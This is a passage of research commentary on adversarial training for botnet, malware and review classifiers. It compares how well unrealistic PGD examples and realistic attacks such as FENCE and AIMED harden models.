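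A better explanation for the botnet result is that both attacks exploited the same column, the number of bytes sent from port 443. PGD changed every column it could, but both it and FENCE changed this one most. Training on PGD's records could therefore teach the network not to rely on that column, even though the rest of each record was nonsense. In the film reviews, by contrast, the synonym attack produced a much wider range of examples than the misspelling attack, so training on misspellings did not cover many of the synonym examples.

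The malware comparison does not separate the effect of realism from the effect of the size of the change. AIMED's realistic changes averaged 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while PGD's unrealistic changes averaged 0.02 times that distance. In addition, the model was a random forest, which has no useful gradient, so PGD's examples came from a substitute neural network. Larger unrealistic changes, or ones aimed at the forest itself, might have helped more.

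The perfect botnet scores also call for some caution, because FENCE follows gradients and the hardened networks were tested against no other realistic attack. A search like the one in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* would be a much better test of whether the networks are robust or just hard to attack using gradients.

The benefit of training on half-categories depends on how the model behaves between real categories. Suppose a network classifies "single" and "parent" applicants correctly but misclassifies a mixture of the two. Training on the mixture fixes an error that no applicant could trigger. If the network also misclassifies "parent" applicants, the same training might correct that error too, but it isn't guaranteed to.

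If training on a few unrealistic examples doesn't protect a model, adding more is unlikely to help. Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of misspelled texts and raised the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and neither change improved protection. A defender could therefore harden a model on a small batch of unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, test it against a few realistic attacks, and generate realistic training examples only if the unrealistic ones made no difference.
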